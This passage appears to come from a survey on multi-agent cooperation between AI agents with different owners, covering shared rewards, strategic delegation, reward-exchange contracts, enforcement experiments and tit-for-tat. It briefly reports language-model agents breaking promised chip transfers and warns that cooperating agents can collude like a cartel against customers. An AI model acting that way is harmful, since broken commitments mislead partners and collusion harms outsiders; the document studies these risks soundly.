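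Du and colleagues argue that an agent needs to reciprocate with like-minded partners and resist exploitation by others, and that it must meet diverse behaviour in training to learn both. Training with varied partners can teach both skills when each agent learns from its own payoffs. In experiments by Weis and colleagues, this kind of training led self-interested agents to cooperate. Under a fully shared reward, training with varied partners can make an agent a better teammate, but it gives the agent no reason to protect its owner's share.

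## Would an owner choose a shared reward for its own agent?

A company that owns all the agents can train every one of them on a shared reward. If the agents have different owners, each owner decides what its own agent trains on. Suppose two owners each choose between two training rewards, their own payoff or the shared reward, and the agents then play the example matrix once. An agent trained on its owner's payoff defects and a team-trained agent cooperates, so the owners receive:

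| | Column's owner chooses shared reward | Column's owner chooses own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's owner chooses shared reward** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row's owner chooses own payoff** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs of the original Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the other owner chooses, an owner gets 1 point more by training its agent selfishly, so both do, and each gets 1 point. Shared reward removes the dilemma from the agents' game, but the owners still face it when they choose their agents' rewards. The same is true with learned policies, going by Lerer and Peysakhovich's scores in Coins, where an owner does better with a selfish agent whichever of the two rewards the other owner chooses.

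This argument assumes that the agents meet only once and that the opponent can't respond to an owner's choice. If they meet repeatedly, an owner can use an agent that reacts to its partner's behaviour, whatever reward the partner trained on. The second assumption makes no difference in this matrix if the opponent is selfish, since it would defect anyway. In some other games, an owner benefits from unilaterally choosing a generous agent if the opponent can respond to that choice.

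### Leading a partner into a Stag Hunt

One such game is Stag Hunt, in which fear is the only reason not to cooperate. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked what happens when a designer controls only one agent and the others are still learning. Each player hunts or forages. Both get *h* if they hunt together and *m* if they both forage. If only one hunts, the hunter gets *g* and the forager gets *c*, where *h* > *c* ≥ *m* > *g*. A prosocial agent trains on

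$$U_i = (1-\alpha)\,r_i + \alpha\, r_j$$

where $r_i$ is its own payoff, $r_j$ is its partner's and α is the weight it gives the partner. With α = 0 the agent is selfish, and with α = ½ it trains on the average of the two payoffs, which is a shared reward.

Suppose an agent expects its partner to hunt with probability *p*. Hunting is the better choice if *p* is above

$$p^* = \frac{(m-g)-\alpha(c-g)}{h+m-g-c}$$

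A higher α lowers this threshold. If hunting together is worth 2 points, foraging is always worth 1 and hunting alone loses 2, the threshold is ¾ for a selfish agent and ⅜ for one with a shared reward.

Peysakhovich and Lerer assume that each agent does what is best given its expectation that its partner will hunt, then raises that expectation after seeing its partner hunt and lowers it after seeing its partner forage. Two agents that start above their thresholds therefore keep hunting, and two that start below keep foraging. They prove that making either player more prosocial widens the range of starting expectations that lead to joint hunting.

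Suppose both agents start with an expectation of 0.7 and move it a tenth of the way towards what they have just seen. Two selfish agents forage forever, because 0.7 is below ¾. If one of them has a shared reward instead, it hunts. Its selfish partner's expectation rises to 0.73 and then to about 0.76, so the partner starts hunting in the third round. Compared with foraging, the prosocial agent's owner loses 3 points in each of the first two rounds and gains 1 point in every later round, so it has made up the loss by the end of the eighth round.

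This doesn't work from every starting point. If both agents start at 0.5 and learn at the same speed, the prosocial agent gives up before its partner is confident enough to hunt. With a large enough α, an agent hunts regardless of what it expects its partner to do, but with these payoffs α would have to be 1, so the agent would ignore its owner's payoff entirely.

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents that learned by trial and error on this matrix, varying the penalty for hunting alone. Selfish pairs often ended up foraging when the penalty was large. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, but neither change guaranteed joint hunting.

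They also tested groups of five, in which each agent chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. When four agents were connected only to a fifth in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone would hunt. A single prosocial agent had little influence when all five were connected to each other. With the payoffs above, a selfish agent with four neighbours breaks even by hunting only if three of them hunt, so one hunting neighbour isn't enough to make hunting worthwhile.

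In another five-player game, even making everyone prosocial didn't help much. Each agent chose an effort from 0 to 5, which was subtracted from its own payoff, and the group's result depended on the lowest effort. If all five make the same effort and one adds a unit, the lowest effort stays the same and the total payoff falls by 1. A shared reward therefore gives no agent a reason to raise its effort alone. Agents that start with random choices also rarely see high effort rewarded, since the other four all choose 3 or more only one time in 16.

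Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained pairs of agents on games with many steps. In one, a plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it young, but 2 points to both players if either picked it ripe. Making only one agent prosocial raised that agent's original payoff in this game, because once one agent waits for plants to ripen, the other easily learns to wait too. This helped little in a game where a stag chased the nearest agent. An agent that was still moving at random usually ran into the stag alone and lost points, so even a prosocial agent learned to keep away.

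These results depend on the partner learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that an owner does better with a selfish agent if the partner won't adapt enough to start hunting, and that a prosocial agent may be exploited in a social dilemma.

The theorem doesn't carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt, a selfish agent that becomes sure its partner will hunt does best to hunt too. In the example Prisoner's Dilemma matrix, a selfish agent gets 1 point more by defecting however likely its partner is to cooperate, so a partner's generosity never gives it a reason to cooperate.

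### Goals that an opponent can see

In the Stag Hunt experiments, a partner learned about an agent by watching it play. An owner might also influence a partner by revealing the agent's goals in advance. Economists call this strategic delegation, and the idea comes from research on bargaining.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000. A seller who sees the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Hiring an agent can have the same effect. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than its customer can, because backing down would damage its reputation in later cases.

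Schelling's buyer gains by becoming tougher, at the seller's expense. But visible goals can also help both sides cooperate. In the example matrix, suppose an owner trains its agent on the owner's own payoff, minus 2 points whenever the agent defects against a cooperator. The agent's training reward is then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
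| **Agent defects** | 1 | 1 |

This agent does best by matching its partner. If it can see that its partner is selfish, it expects defection and defects too, so its owner gets 1, the same as with a selfish agent. If both agents have this reward and can see it, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and gives each owner 2. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the agents have to settle on cooperation. An owner loses nothing by choosing this reward and may gain a point. But if the rewards are hidden, the agent may wrongly expect cooperation from a selfish partner, and its owner then gets 0.

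In some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, owners could choose shared reward independently and have no reason to switch, provided the agents can see each other's rewards. In the variant with S = −2, a team-trained agent that knows its partner is selfish also defects, so its owner loses nothing. If both owners choose shared reward and their agents coordinate on cooperation, each owner gets 2 and would get only 1 by switching to a selfish agent. In the original matrix, seeing the partner's reward doesn't help, because a team-trained agent cooperates even with a partner it knows will defect.

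Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1990) proved a much more general result in *Observable Contracts*. If players hire agents and everyone knows the agents' contracts, any Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without hurting another, can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with agents. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats. So delegation can produce cooperation, but the owners have to choose suitable contracts, and a contract that tells each agent to maximise the total isn't always suitable.

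### Which goals survive?

Related research examines which preferences would spread if people with higher actual payoffs had more children or more imitators. The same reasoning applies to developers who copy whichever training reward earns the most.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, cite a result by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya that covers the Prisoner's Dilemma. When players can see each other's preferences, a population in which each player maximises their own payoff isn't stable if it ends up in mutual defection. For example, agents with the 2-point penalty earn 1 against selfish agents, the same as selfish agents earn against each other, but they can earn 2 when they meet other agents with the penalty, so their numbers can grow.

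Heifetz and colleagues prove that some distortion of a player's goals benefits that player in almost every game where players choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how much to produce. A distortion affects the player's payoff directly, by changing what the player does, and indirectly, by changing what others do in response. The direct loss from a very small distortion is negligible because, with others' actions fixed, the player's payoff barely changes near its best action. The indirect effect usually isn't negligible, and it is a gain if the distortion is in the right direction.

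The proof doesn't cover pure equilibria in games with a finite number of moves, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix. In that matrix, an agent defects whatever its partner does if it gives its partner's payoff less than half the weight of its own, and cooperates whatever its partner does if it gives it more than half. A small distortion of the agent's reward therefore doesn't change the agent's move, and a large one has no indirect effect when the partner is selfish, because a selfish partner defects either way.

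A version of the example that Heifetz and colleagues use shows how much generosity can pay when the indirect effect is favourable. Two agents each choose an effort *x*, and each owner's payoff is

$$x_i\left(11 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_j - x_i\right)$$

Each agent's effort makes the other's more productive. Suppose both agents can see what the other trains on and play the resulting equilibrium. The table gives an owner's payoff when its agent adds none, a quarter or all of the partner's payoff to its own:

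| Owner's choice | Partner adds none | Partner adds a quarter | Partner adds all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Add none (selfish)** | 53.8 | 55.6 | 61.7 |
| **Add a quarter** | 54.0 | 56.0 | 62.7 |
| **Add all (shared reward)** | 51.9 | 53.8 | 60.5 |

Adding a quarter is the best of these choices whatever the partner does. The slightly generous agent works harder, its partner works harder in response, and the generous agent's owner gains more than it loses. Shared reward is so generous that its owner would do better with a selfish agent. Yet if both owners chose shared reward, each would get 60.5, compared with 56 if both added a quarter. So even when goals are visible and partners adapt, the choice between shared reward and a selfish agent is still a Prisoner's Dilemma in this game. An owner acting alone would add a quarter, and both owners would choose shared reward only under a binding agreement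 or some other constraint.

If the agents are rivals, visible goals can make things worse. Suppose each chooses an output and each owner's payoff is

$$x_i\left(19 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_j - x_i\right)$$

Two selfish agents earn their owners 57.8 each. If one owner trains its agent to overvalue each unit of output by 1 point, the agent produces more and its rival cuts back, so the first owner gets 58.0 and the other 55.8. If both owners do this, they get 56 each. In the model of Heifetz and colleagues, a population playing this game converges on exactly this overvaluation. Owners who can reveal their agents' goals will therefore choose goals that make opponents respond in their favour, and against a rival those goals are usually aggressive rather than cooperative.

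### When goals are hidden

All these gains shrink when opponents can't see an agent's goals. In the rivals' game, the overvaluation that survives falls from 1 point to about 0.5 if the agents see each other's goals in only half of their encounters, and to zero if they never do.

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) reports a theorem by Michael Katz that if contracts are hidden, a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with and without agents. The example matrix has one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, so that remains the only equilibrium outcome when contracts are hidden. An owner could announce that its agent has a cooperative reward, but the owner would gain by secretly using a selfish one, so the other side has no reason to believe the announcement.

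Koçkesen and Ok show that hiring an agent can still influence an opponent who sees the hiring but not the contract. In their example, one player offers either $1 or $5 out of $6, and the other accepts or refuses. The responder would normally accept $1. But if the responder pays to hire an agent, which would waste money if the agent were going to accept $1, the proposer can infer that the agent has instructions to refuse it, and so offers $5. This works because the game already has a second Nash equilibrium that is better for the responder. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium for the opponent to infer.

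Hidden goals harm cooperation less when similar agents tend to meet each other. According to *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2019), evolution favours pure self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed, so that people with a rare new preference almost never meet. In the example matrix, a team-trained agent in a mostly selfish population averages 2 points times its chance of meeting another team-trained agent, while a selfish agent averages about 1. Team-trained agents therefore score higher if more than half of their encounters are with each other, even if no agent can see another's reward.

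### What would it take to see an AI agent's goals?

An owner can publish its agent's training reward, but a partner needs to know that the agent it is facing was trained on that reward. Even a verified reward isn't enough to predict behaviour. In the coin-splitting game, the team-trained language models lost most of their points to selfish partners through behaviour that also lowered the total, so a partner could not have predicted their play well from their reward alone. A partner would need evidence about the finished policy, such as tests in many situations, including ones where the agent could gain by defecting.

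The goals must also be hard to change afterwards. Schelling notes that the seller of the house might pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet, and then the bet would no longer hold the price down. Koçkesen and Ok assume that the owner and agent can't renegotiate their contract once play starts. After an inspection, the owner of an AI agent could retrain it, replace it or change its instructions, so the partner would need assurance that the inspected version is the one in use.

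The partner also has to be able to use what it learns. In many of the experiments described so far, agents had fixed policies when they met strangers and received no information about how those strangers had trained. Such an agent could respond to a partner's goals only if it had learned to do so in training, where its partners' goals varied and its inputs included evidence about those goals.

One way to make goals visible is to let agents read each other's code before they act. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* cites research on this idea, called program equilibrium, as a possible way for players who delegate to avoid bad outcomes. In the simplest case, an owner submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. This is easy to check in a few lines of code but much harder in a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions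 or billions of numbers. Two networks that both cooperate reliably may have none of those numbers in common.

Imperfect evidence may be enough if faking it carries a high penalty. Heifetz and colleagues consider a version of their example in which players can misrepresent their goals, with a penalty that rises with the size of the lie. Distorted goals survive, but players exaggerate them. In the rivals' game, if the penalty is the square of the exaggeration, agents that really overvalue each unit by 0.8 points appear to overvalue it by 1. If lying carries no penalty, opponents ignore the signals.

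How much an inspection reveals may matter more than how often it happens. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, explains that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed that a signal fully revealing an opponent's preferences can undermine equilibria such as mutual defection, even if players rarely receive it. In the example matrix, suppose agents with the 2-point penalty cooperate only when both are certain of each other's rewards. If that happens in one meeting out of ten, they average 1.1 points with each other and still get 1 against selfish agents. But Pardo proves that when the signal is almost uninformative, these equilibria remain stable however often players receive it.

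## Can separate owners agree to share rewards?

Two owners who would each choose a selfish agent can do better by signing a contract to exchange part of what they earn. The contract changes the original payoffs, which a shared training reward leaves alone. Suppose the owners in the example matrix each agree to keep 60% of their payoff and pay the other 40%. If Row cooperates and Column defects, Column's owner earns 3, keeps 1.8 and pays 1.2 to Row's owner:

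| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.2, 1.8 |
| **Row defects** | 1.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, each owner gets more if its agent cooperates, whatever the other agent does. Neither has to inspect the other's agent, because even an owner that cares only about its own payoff wants its agent to cooperate. If the other agent defects, a cooperator's owner still gets 1.2, more than the 1 it would get if both defected. Both owners have a reason to sign, since they get 2 each with the contract and 1 each without it. But this works only if both owners pay what they owe.

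### How much can each owner keep?

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call this arrangement *reward exchange*. Each of *n* players keeps a share *s* of its payoff and divides the rest equally among the others, so player *i* ends up with

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

The *self-interest level* of a game is the largest share that players can keep while cooperation remains the better choice whatever the others do. In the example matrix, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. After the exchange, the cooperator bears only *s* of the loss and receives 1 − *s* of the partner's gain, so cooperation is better if

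$$2(1-s) > s, \quad \text{that is, if } s < \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Each owner can therefore keep up to two-thirds of its payoff, though at exactly two-thirds it gets the same either way. Keeping half is the same as averaging the two payoffs, so owners who pool everything share more than they need to.

Larger groups usually have to share more. In the public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6, a player who contributes a unit loses 0.6 and gives each of the others 0.4. Each player can keep up to 40% of its own reward without losing by contributing, compared with 25% under full pooling. The limit is the multiplier divided by the number of players, so with 40 players and the same multiplier each could keep only 4%. Sharing this much needn't make anyone poorer, because if all the players earn the same, each receives as much as it gives away. But each player's income then depends mostly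 on what the others earn.

Owners can sometimes keep more of their reward by choosing whom to share it with. Willis and colleagues describe two three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a defector gains 1 point and a cooperator gives away 3 points' worth of benefit. If the other two players split that benefit, each player can keep three-fifths of its reward. If the players form a circle and each one's cooperation helps only the next, each can keep three-quarters by giving a quarter to the player who helps it and nothing to the third.

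The method is guaranteed to work only where cooperating always raises the total. It doesn't in the earlier variant with S = −2, where each owner would have to give away more than 60% of its reward to make cooperation dominant. In the variant with T = 6, the total is highest when one agent exploits the other, but an equal exchange of rewards would still give each owner 3.

### Reward exchange in Markov games

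In 2025, Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level of three games from the Melting Pot suite. They trained groups of agents on their own rewards, then gradually reduced the share each agent kept, continuing training after each reduction. The agents therefore had to unlearn selfish habits, which made the test harder. The estimate is the largest share at which the group's total reward, over five training runs, was not statistically worse than the best total measured.

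| Game | Players | Share each keeps under full pooling | Largest share each can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 14% | 29–33% |
| Cleanup | 7 | 14% | 25–29% |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | 20% | Exchange did not help |

In Commons Harvest, the apple-harvesting game, the average group score rose abruptly, from 295 points when each agent kept a third of its reward to 540 when it kept 29%. At 29%, an agent still values a point of its own 2.5 times as much as a point for any one of the other six agents. In Cleanup, the total rose more gradually, from 3,646 when agents kept 33% to 4,613 when they kept 25%.

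Willis and colleagues then repeated the training in these two games with agents that had previously played only alone. Agents that kept the estimated share did slightly better than agents that pooled everything. This may be because an agent that keeps more of its own reward can more easily learn which of its actions earned it.

Exchange failed to help in Externality Mushrooms because the agents hadn't learned what was already in their own interest, and a contract between owners can't fix that. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish player gains by eating the green ones, which benefit everybody. The benefit arrives many steps later, when other players eat the new mushrooms. Agents learned this when they started alone and gained companions one at a time, but never when they started in a full group of five.

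### Will agents sign?

The researchers imposed the exchange in those experiments. Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, let two learning agents decide whether to exchange rewards in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the example's payoffs all lowered by 3. In one version, each agent chose a move and whether to share in every round, and the two split their payoffs only if both chose to share. The agents learned to defect and not to share.

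In another version, the agents could swap half of their own future rewards for half of the other's, but only if both agreed. These agents drifted into defection at first, then learned to cooperate. When they could swap a tenth at a time, they ended up keeping about 40% of their own rewards, well below the two-thirds limit. The results probably differed from those of the first version because a swap stayed in force until both agents agreed to reverse it, whereas an agent in the first version could defect and refuse to share in the same round.

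With more than two owners, one may prefer to stay out of a contract that the others sign. Suppose three of the four players in the public goods game pool their payoffs. They contribute and get 1.2 each, while the fourth contributes nothing and gets 2.2. It would get only 1.6 by joining. A rule that the contract takes effect only if everyone signs would solve this, because refusing would then leave the fourth player with 1. But the other three would still gain by signing a smaller contract among themselves, so the fourth may not believe that they will follow the rule.

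Owners can also attach payments to particular actions instead of sharing everything they earn, as in the earlier contract that made a defector pay a cooperator 2 points. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell study contracts that one player proposes and any other can veto. In the example matrix, cooperation becomes dominant if a defector must pay the other player a fine of more than 1 point. A fine of 1.5 points produces the same payoffs as an equal split.

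Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame perfect equilibrium achieves the highest total if one player makes the proposal, everyone can see the state of the game, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. Their proof shows that the proposer can take the whole gain. In the example matrix, Row's owner could propose a contract that enforces cooperation and charges Column's owner 1 point for signing. Column's owner would end with 1, no better than under mutual defection, and Row's owner would end with 3. Limiting the payments could make the division fairer but might lower the total. The highest total is no longer guaranteed if several players can make proposals.

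They also trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games. Contracts led to higher total reward than selfish training or voluntary gifts in almost every case. In one game, cars block an ambulance that loses 100 points for every step it is late, while a car loses only 1. The cars' owners would lose by letting it through for nothing, but the ambulance can gain by giving them some of its reward in return. Contracts can therefore raise the total even when the better outcome would otherwise leave some owners worse off.

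### CoopEval: contracts compared with other arrangements

The most direct comparison comes from CoopEval, in which Tewolde and colleagues tested language models with contracts and three alternatives. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave it four dilemmas:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the example matrix;
- a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5;
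- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest money with another, who decides whether to share the returns;
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each pick a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, but whoever picked it gains 2 points and the other loses 2. If they pick the same number, both receive it.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Tewolde and colleagues tested every match-up three times, for more than 50,000 decisions.

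Under *repetition*, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under *reputation*, they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. A *mediator* was a published rule that chose moves for anyone who delegated to it, such as "cooperate if both players delegate, defect if only one does". A *contract* set a payment to or from the other players for each action. The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. A contract took effect only if every player signed, and the game then made the payments automatically.

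Scores run from 0%, the payoff if everyone defects, to 100%, the payoff if everyone cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated selection, starting with equal numbers of each model and letting those with higher payoffs become more common over 1,000 steps:

| Arrangement | Gain from cooperation, equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
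| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these arrangements can sustain cooperation between selfish players, although universal defection remains an equilibrium. The large differences in the first column therefore come from how well the models used the arrangements. GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to delegate to a good mediator but found contracts easier. One good contract proposal was usually enough, because the players could vote for it. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did.

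Selection made cooperation rarer when there was no mechanism and more common when there was one. This is good evidence that contracts don't depend on generosity, and the models' most common stated reason for their choices was maximising their own payoff. But selection only changed the mix of six existing models, so it didn't produce agents trained to exploit a contract or write a misleading one.

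The payments in a signed contract can also leave a signer worse off than the original dilemma would. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, while the Qwen model averaged 1.78. The results varied widely between repetitions.

### Enforcement

CoopEval assumed that agreements are perfectly enforced. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens without perfect enforcement. Two copies of a language model cross a board of red and blue squares, spending a chip of the matching colour on each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Each gets 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over. Each can promise to spend chips on some of the other's later steps,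 but nothing forces them to keep the promise.

Across six models, players failed to keep 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. When the players could negotiate a contract that a program enforced, their combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

The form of the contract also mattered. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract written as code, and 46% when another language model enforced the agreement by rereading the players' conversation. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of steps, slightly too few to finish. Players with the conversational contract made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, often because they thought the contract already covered those trades.

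On boards where only one player needed help, contracts written as code raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The stronger player's owner would have had little reason to sign. In principle, the weaker player could have given up part of its final score in return for help. When Wyse and colleagues allowed such transfers, the deals were often lopsided, and in 39% of cases only one player was to receive anything.

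Willis and colleagues (2023) list several ways to enforce an exchange, including reputation, courts and smart contracts, which are programs that move money when set conditions are met. A smart contract still needs a reliable record of whether those conditions were met. Voluntary gifts are not a substitute for enforcement. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that adding gifts to a game can't change its Nash equilibria, and in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, agents that could only give gifts kept defecting.

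### A common unit

Adding payoffs makes sense only if a point is worth the same to everyone. Suppose Column's owner multiplies all its payoffs in the example matrix by 10. Column's choices are the same as before, since 30 is better than 20 just as 3 is better than 2. But the totals change:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 22 | 30 |
| **Row defects** | 3 | 11 |

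The highest total now comes from Column exploiting Row. If the numbers are dollars, this outcome really does produce the most money, and Column's owner could pay Row's owner for the loss. If they are scores on a scale that Column's owner made up, the shared reward just favours whichever owner chose the bigger numbers.

Many businesses can use money to share rewards. Money is less useful when an agent is supposed to protect its owner's privacy, health or time, because the owners may not agree on a price for these. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a possession that its owner is emotionally attached to, which can't provide the same value to anyone else.

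### Honest reporting and knowledge of others' rewards

Reward exchange gives owners a reason to hide what they earn. If each keeps 60% and gives the other the rest, an owner saves 0.4 points for every point it hides. If both owners hid everything, they would share nothing and the original dilemma would return. Owners can reduce the problem by sharing something that others can check, such as the weight of fish landed instead of the profit from selling it. A fine for defecting removes the need to report payoffs, but someone must be able to tell who defected.

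Mohamed and colleagues point out that makers of rival autonomous vehicles have no reason to tell each other what their vehicles are trying to achieve. In October 2026, they tested whether agents could consider others without seeing their rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses the same prediction for the other agents. If it has learned that eating an apple earns it 1 point, it estimates that another agent that eats one also earns 1 point. It then trains on both its own reward and these estimates.

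In the lever-pulling game Escape Room, the best of these agents reached the same maximum total as agents that saw the true rewards. The two did about equally well in Cleanup. In Commons Harvest, the best of these agents earned twice as much in total as selfish agents, but less than agents that saw the true rewards.

The estimates are accurate only if everyone values the same things. When two of the five agents in Cleanup valued apples at 2 points instead of 1, the method still supported cooperation. But those two agents didn't get more apples, even when the other agents could see their true rewards.

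These estimates remove only part of the obstacle for separate owners. Each agent still needs to see the others' observations and actions during training, which rival companies may also want to keep private. The estimates also change only the training reward, so an owner can still gain by switching to a selfish agent. To exchange actual payments, the owners would need to agree on the figures.

### One operator

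A single operator that owns all the agents, like the warehouse company described earlier, avoids most of these obstacles. It can read every agent's reward and measure them all in its own unit. It has no contract to enforce and nobody to deceive. It also loses nothing if the gains are divided one-sidedly among its agents, as Christoffersen and colleagues note of robot fleets. Learning is still difficult, and the operator may handle that better with partial sharing than with a full team reward, as in the 2025 experiments on Commons Harvest and Cleanup.

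### Harm to outsiders

An agreement to share rewards can benefit the owners who sign it while harming other people. In the earlier game between two rivals, the profit on each unit falls as they produce more. Two selfish agents each produce 7.6 units at a profit of 7.6 per unit, and their owners get 57.8 each. If the owners pool their earnings, each agent cuts its output to 6.3 and the profit per unit rises to 9.5. The owners now get 60.2 each, but their customers get about 17% less of the product and pay more for it. The rivals have solved their dilemma by forming a cartel, and competition law in many countries forbids rivals to agree on prices or output because such agreements harm customers.

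CoopEval contains a similar case, the Traveler's Dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues explain as a story about two sellers who undercut each other, although the models were given only numbers. In this story, cooperation means that both sellers keep their prices high. Contracts raised the average payoff from 2.2 to 4.1, and after selection it reached 5, the payoff when neither seller ever lowers its price. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents that disregard everyone else can amount to collusion and reduce overall welfare.

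Other agreements benefit outsiders. Willis and colleagues (2025) suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their fishing profits, so that each has less to gain from overfishing. This would also benefit people outside the agreement who depend on a healthy ocean. A shared reward that adds up only the signatories' payoffs can't be used to distinguish this agreement from the cartel, because it leaves out both the customers' losses and the outsiders' gains.

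## How does conditional cooperation work when cooperating is not a single action?

Owners who can't enforce a contract can instead protect themselves by using agents that cooperate only while their partners do, which gives each partner a selfish reason to cooperate. Such an agent takes only a line or two of code in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a Markov game, where cooperation is a pattern spread over hundreds of moves, it first has to work out whether its partner is cooperating.

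### Tit-for-tat

The best-known conditional cooperator is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod and Hamilton, 1981) reports that 14 entries and a program that moved at random played one another in games of 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry and had the highest average score. It also won a second tournament with 62 entries, even though the entrants knew the first result.

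Tit-for-tat wins by getting its partners to cooperate, not by outscoring them. Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), attributes its success to four properties. It is *nice*, because it never defects first; *provokable*, because it retaliates against defection; *forgiving*, because it returns to cooperation after retaliating; and *clear*, because a partner can easily recognise the pattern and adapt to it. Contrary to Axelrod's expectation, the tournaments suggested that being slow to anger is a disadvantage, because the longer a defection goes unanswered, the more reason the partner has to think that defecting works.

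A short calculation shows why cooperating is the best reply to it. Suppose a player faces tit-for-tat in the example matrix and values each round at a fraction γ of the round before. (γ can also stand for the chance that there will be another round.) Tit-for-tat remembers only one move. After any cooperation, the player is therefore back where it started, and after any defection, it always faces the same retaliation. If a choice is best once in one of these positions, it is best every time, which leaves three plans to compare:

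| Plan against tit-for-tat | Payoffs by round | Total value | With γ = 0.9 | With γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2/(1 − γ) | 20 | 3.33 |
| Always defect | 3, 1, 1, 1, … | 3 + γ/(1 − γ) | 12 | 3.67 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 3, 0, 3, 0, … | 3/(1 − γ²) | 15.8 | 3.57 |

Cooperating is at least as good as either of the other plans whenever γ is ½ or more. Tit-for-tat cooperates in every round when it plays itself, so it is a best reply to itself for these values of γ, although Lerer and Peysakhovich write that it isn't.

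Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat is exploited only in the first round. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an agent that plays tit-for-tat gets 9 points, compared with 10 for a selfish agent and 0 for an agent that always cooperates.

Tit-for-tat's one-round punishment is sometimes too mild to deter defection. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and γ at 0.6, Garrido-Merchán calculates that alternating between defection and cooperation earns 7.81 against tit-for-tat, while steady cooperation earns 7.5. Grim, which defects forever after one defection, would make cooperation the best reply at the same γ. No punishment works if the players know which round is the last. Both would defect in that round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

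### Memory and the meaning of a move

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has only one state, so a policy that sees only the current state cooperates with the same probability in every round, whatever its partner has done. The partner therefore gets 1 point more in each round by defecting and loses nothing later. Garrido-Merchán concludes that policies without memory can sustain only mutual defection, and that one bit of memory is enough to sustain cooperation.

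In some games, the current state reveals something about past behaviour. A depleted fishing ground, for example, shows that somebody has overfished. But the board in Coins shows only where the players and coins are, so it looks the same whether the partner has just taken its own coin or the agent's. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that no policy based only on the current state can maintain cooperation in Coins or their version of Pong.

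Memory makes cooperation possible, but agents may still learn to defect, as they did in the experiments with a one-round memory described earlier. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore wrote the rule for rewarding and punishing a partner by hand, and used learning only for the parts the rule needs.

Tit-for-tat can't be applied directly to Coins, because the moves are up, down, left and right, and none of them is cooperative in itself. A step to the left may take a player towards its own coin or its partner's, and copying that step would take the agent somewhere else. Comparing the partner's moves with those of a known cooperative policy doesn't work well either, as Grim's failure in the earlier tournament showed, because a cooperative partner may take a different, equally short route to the same coin.

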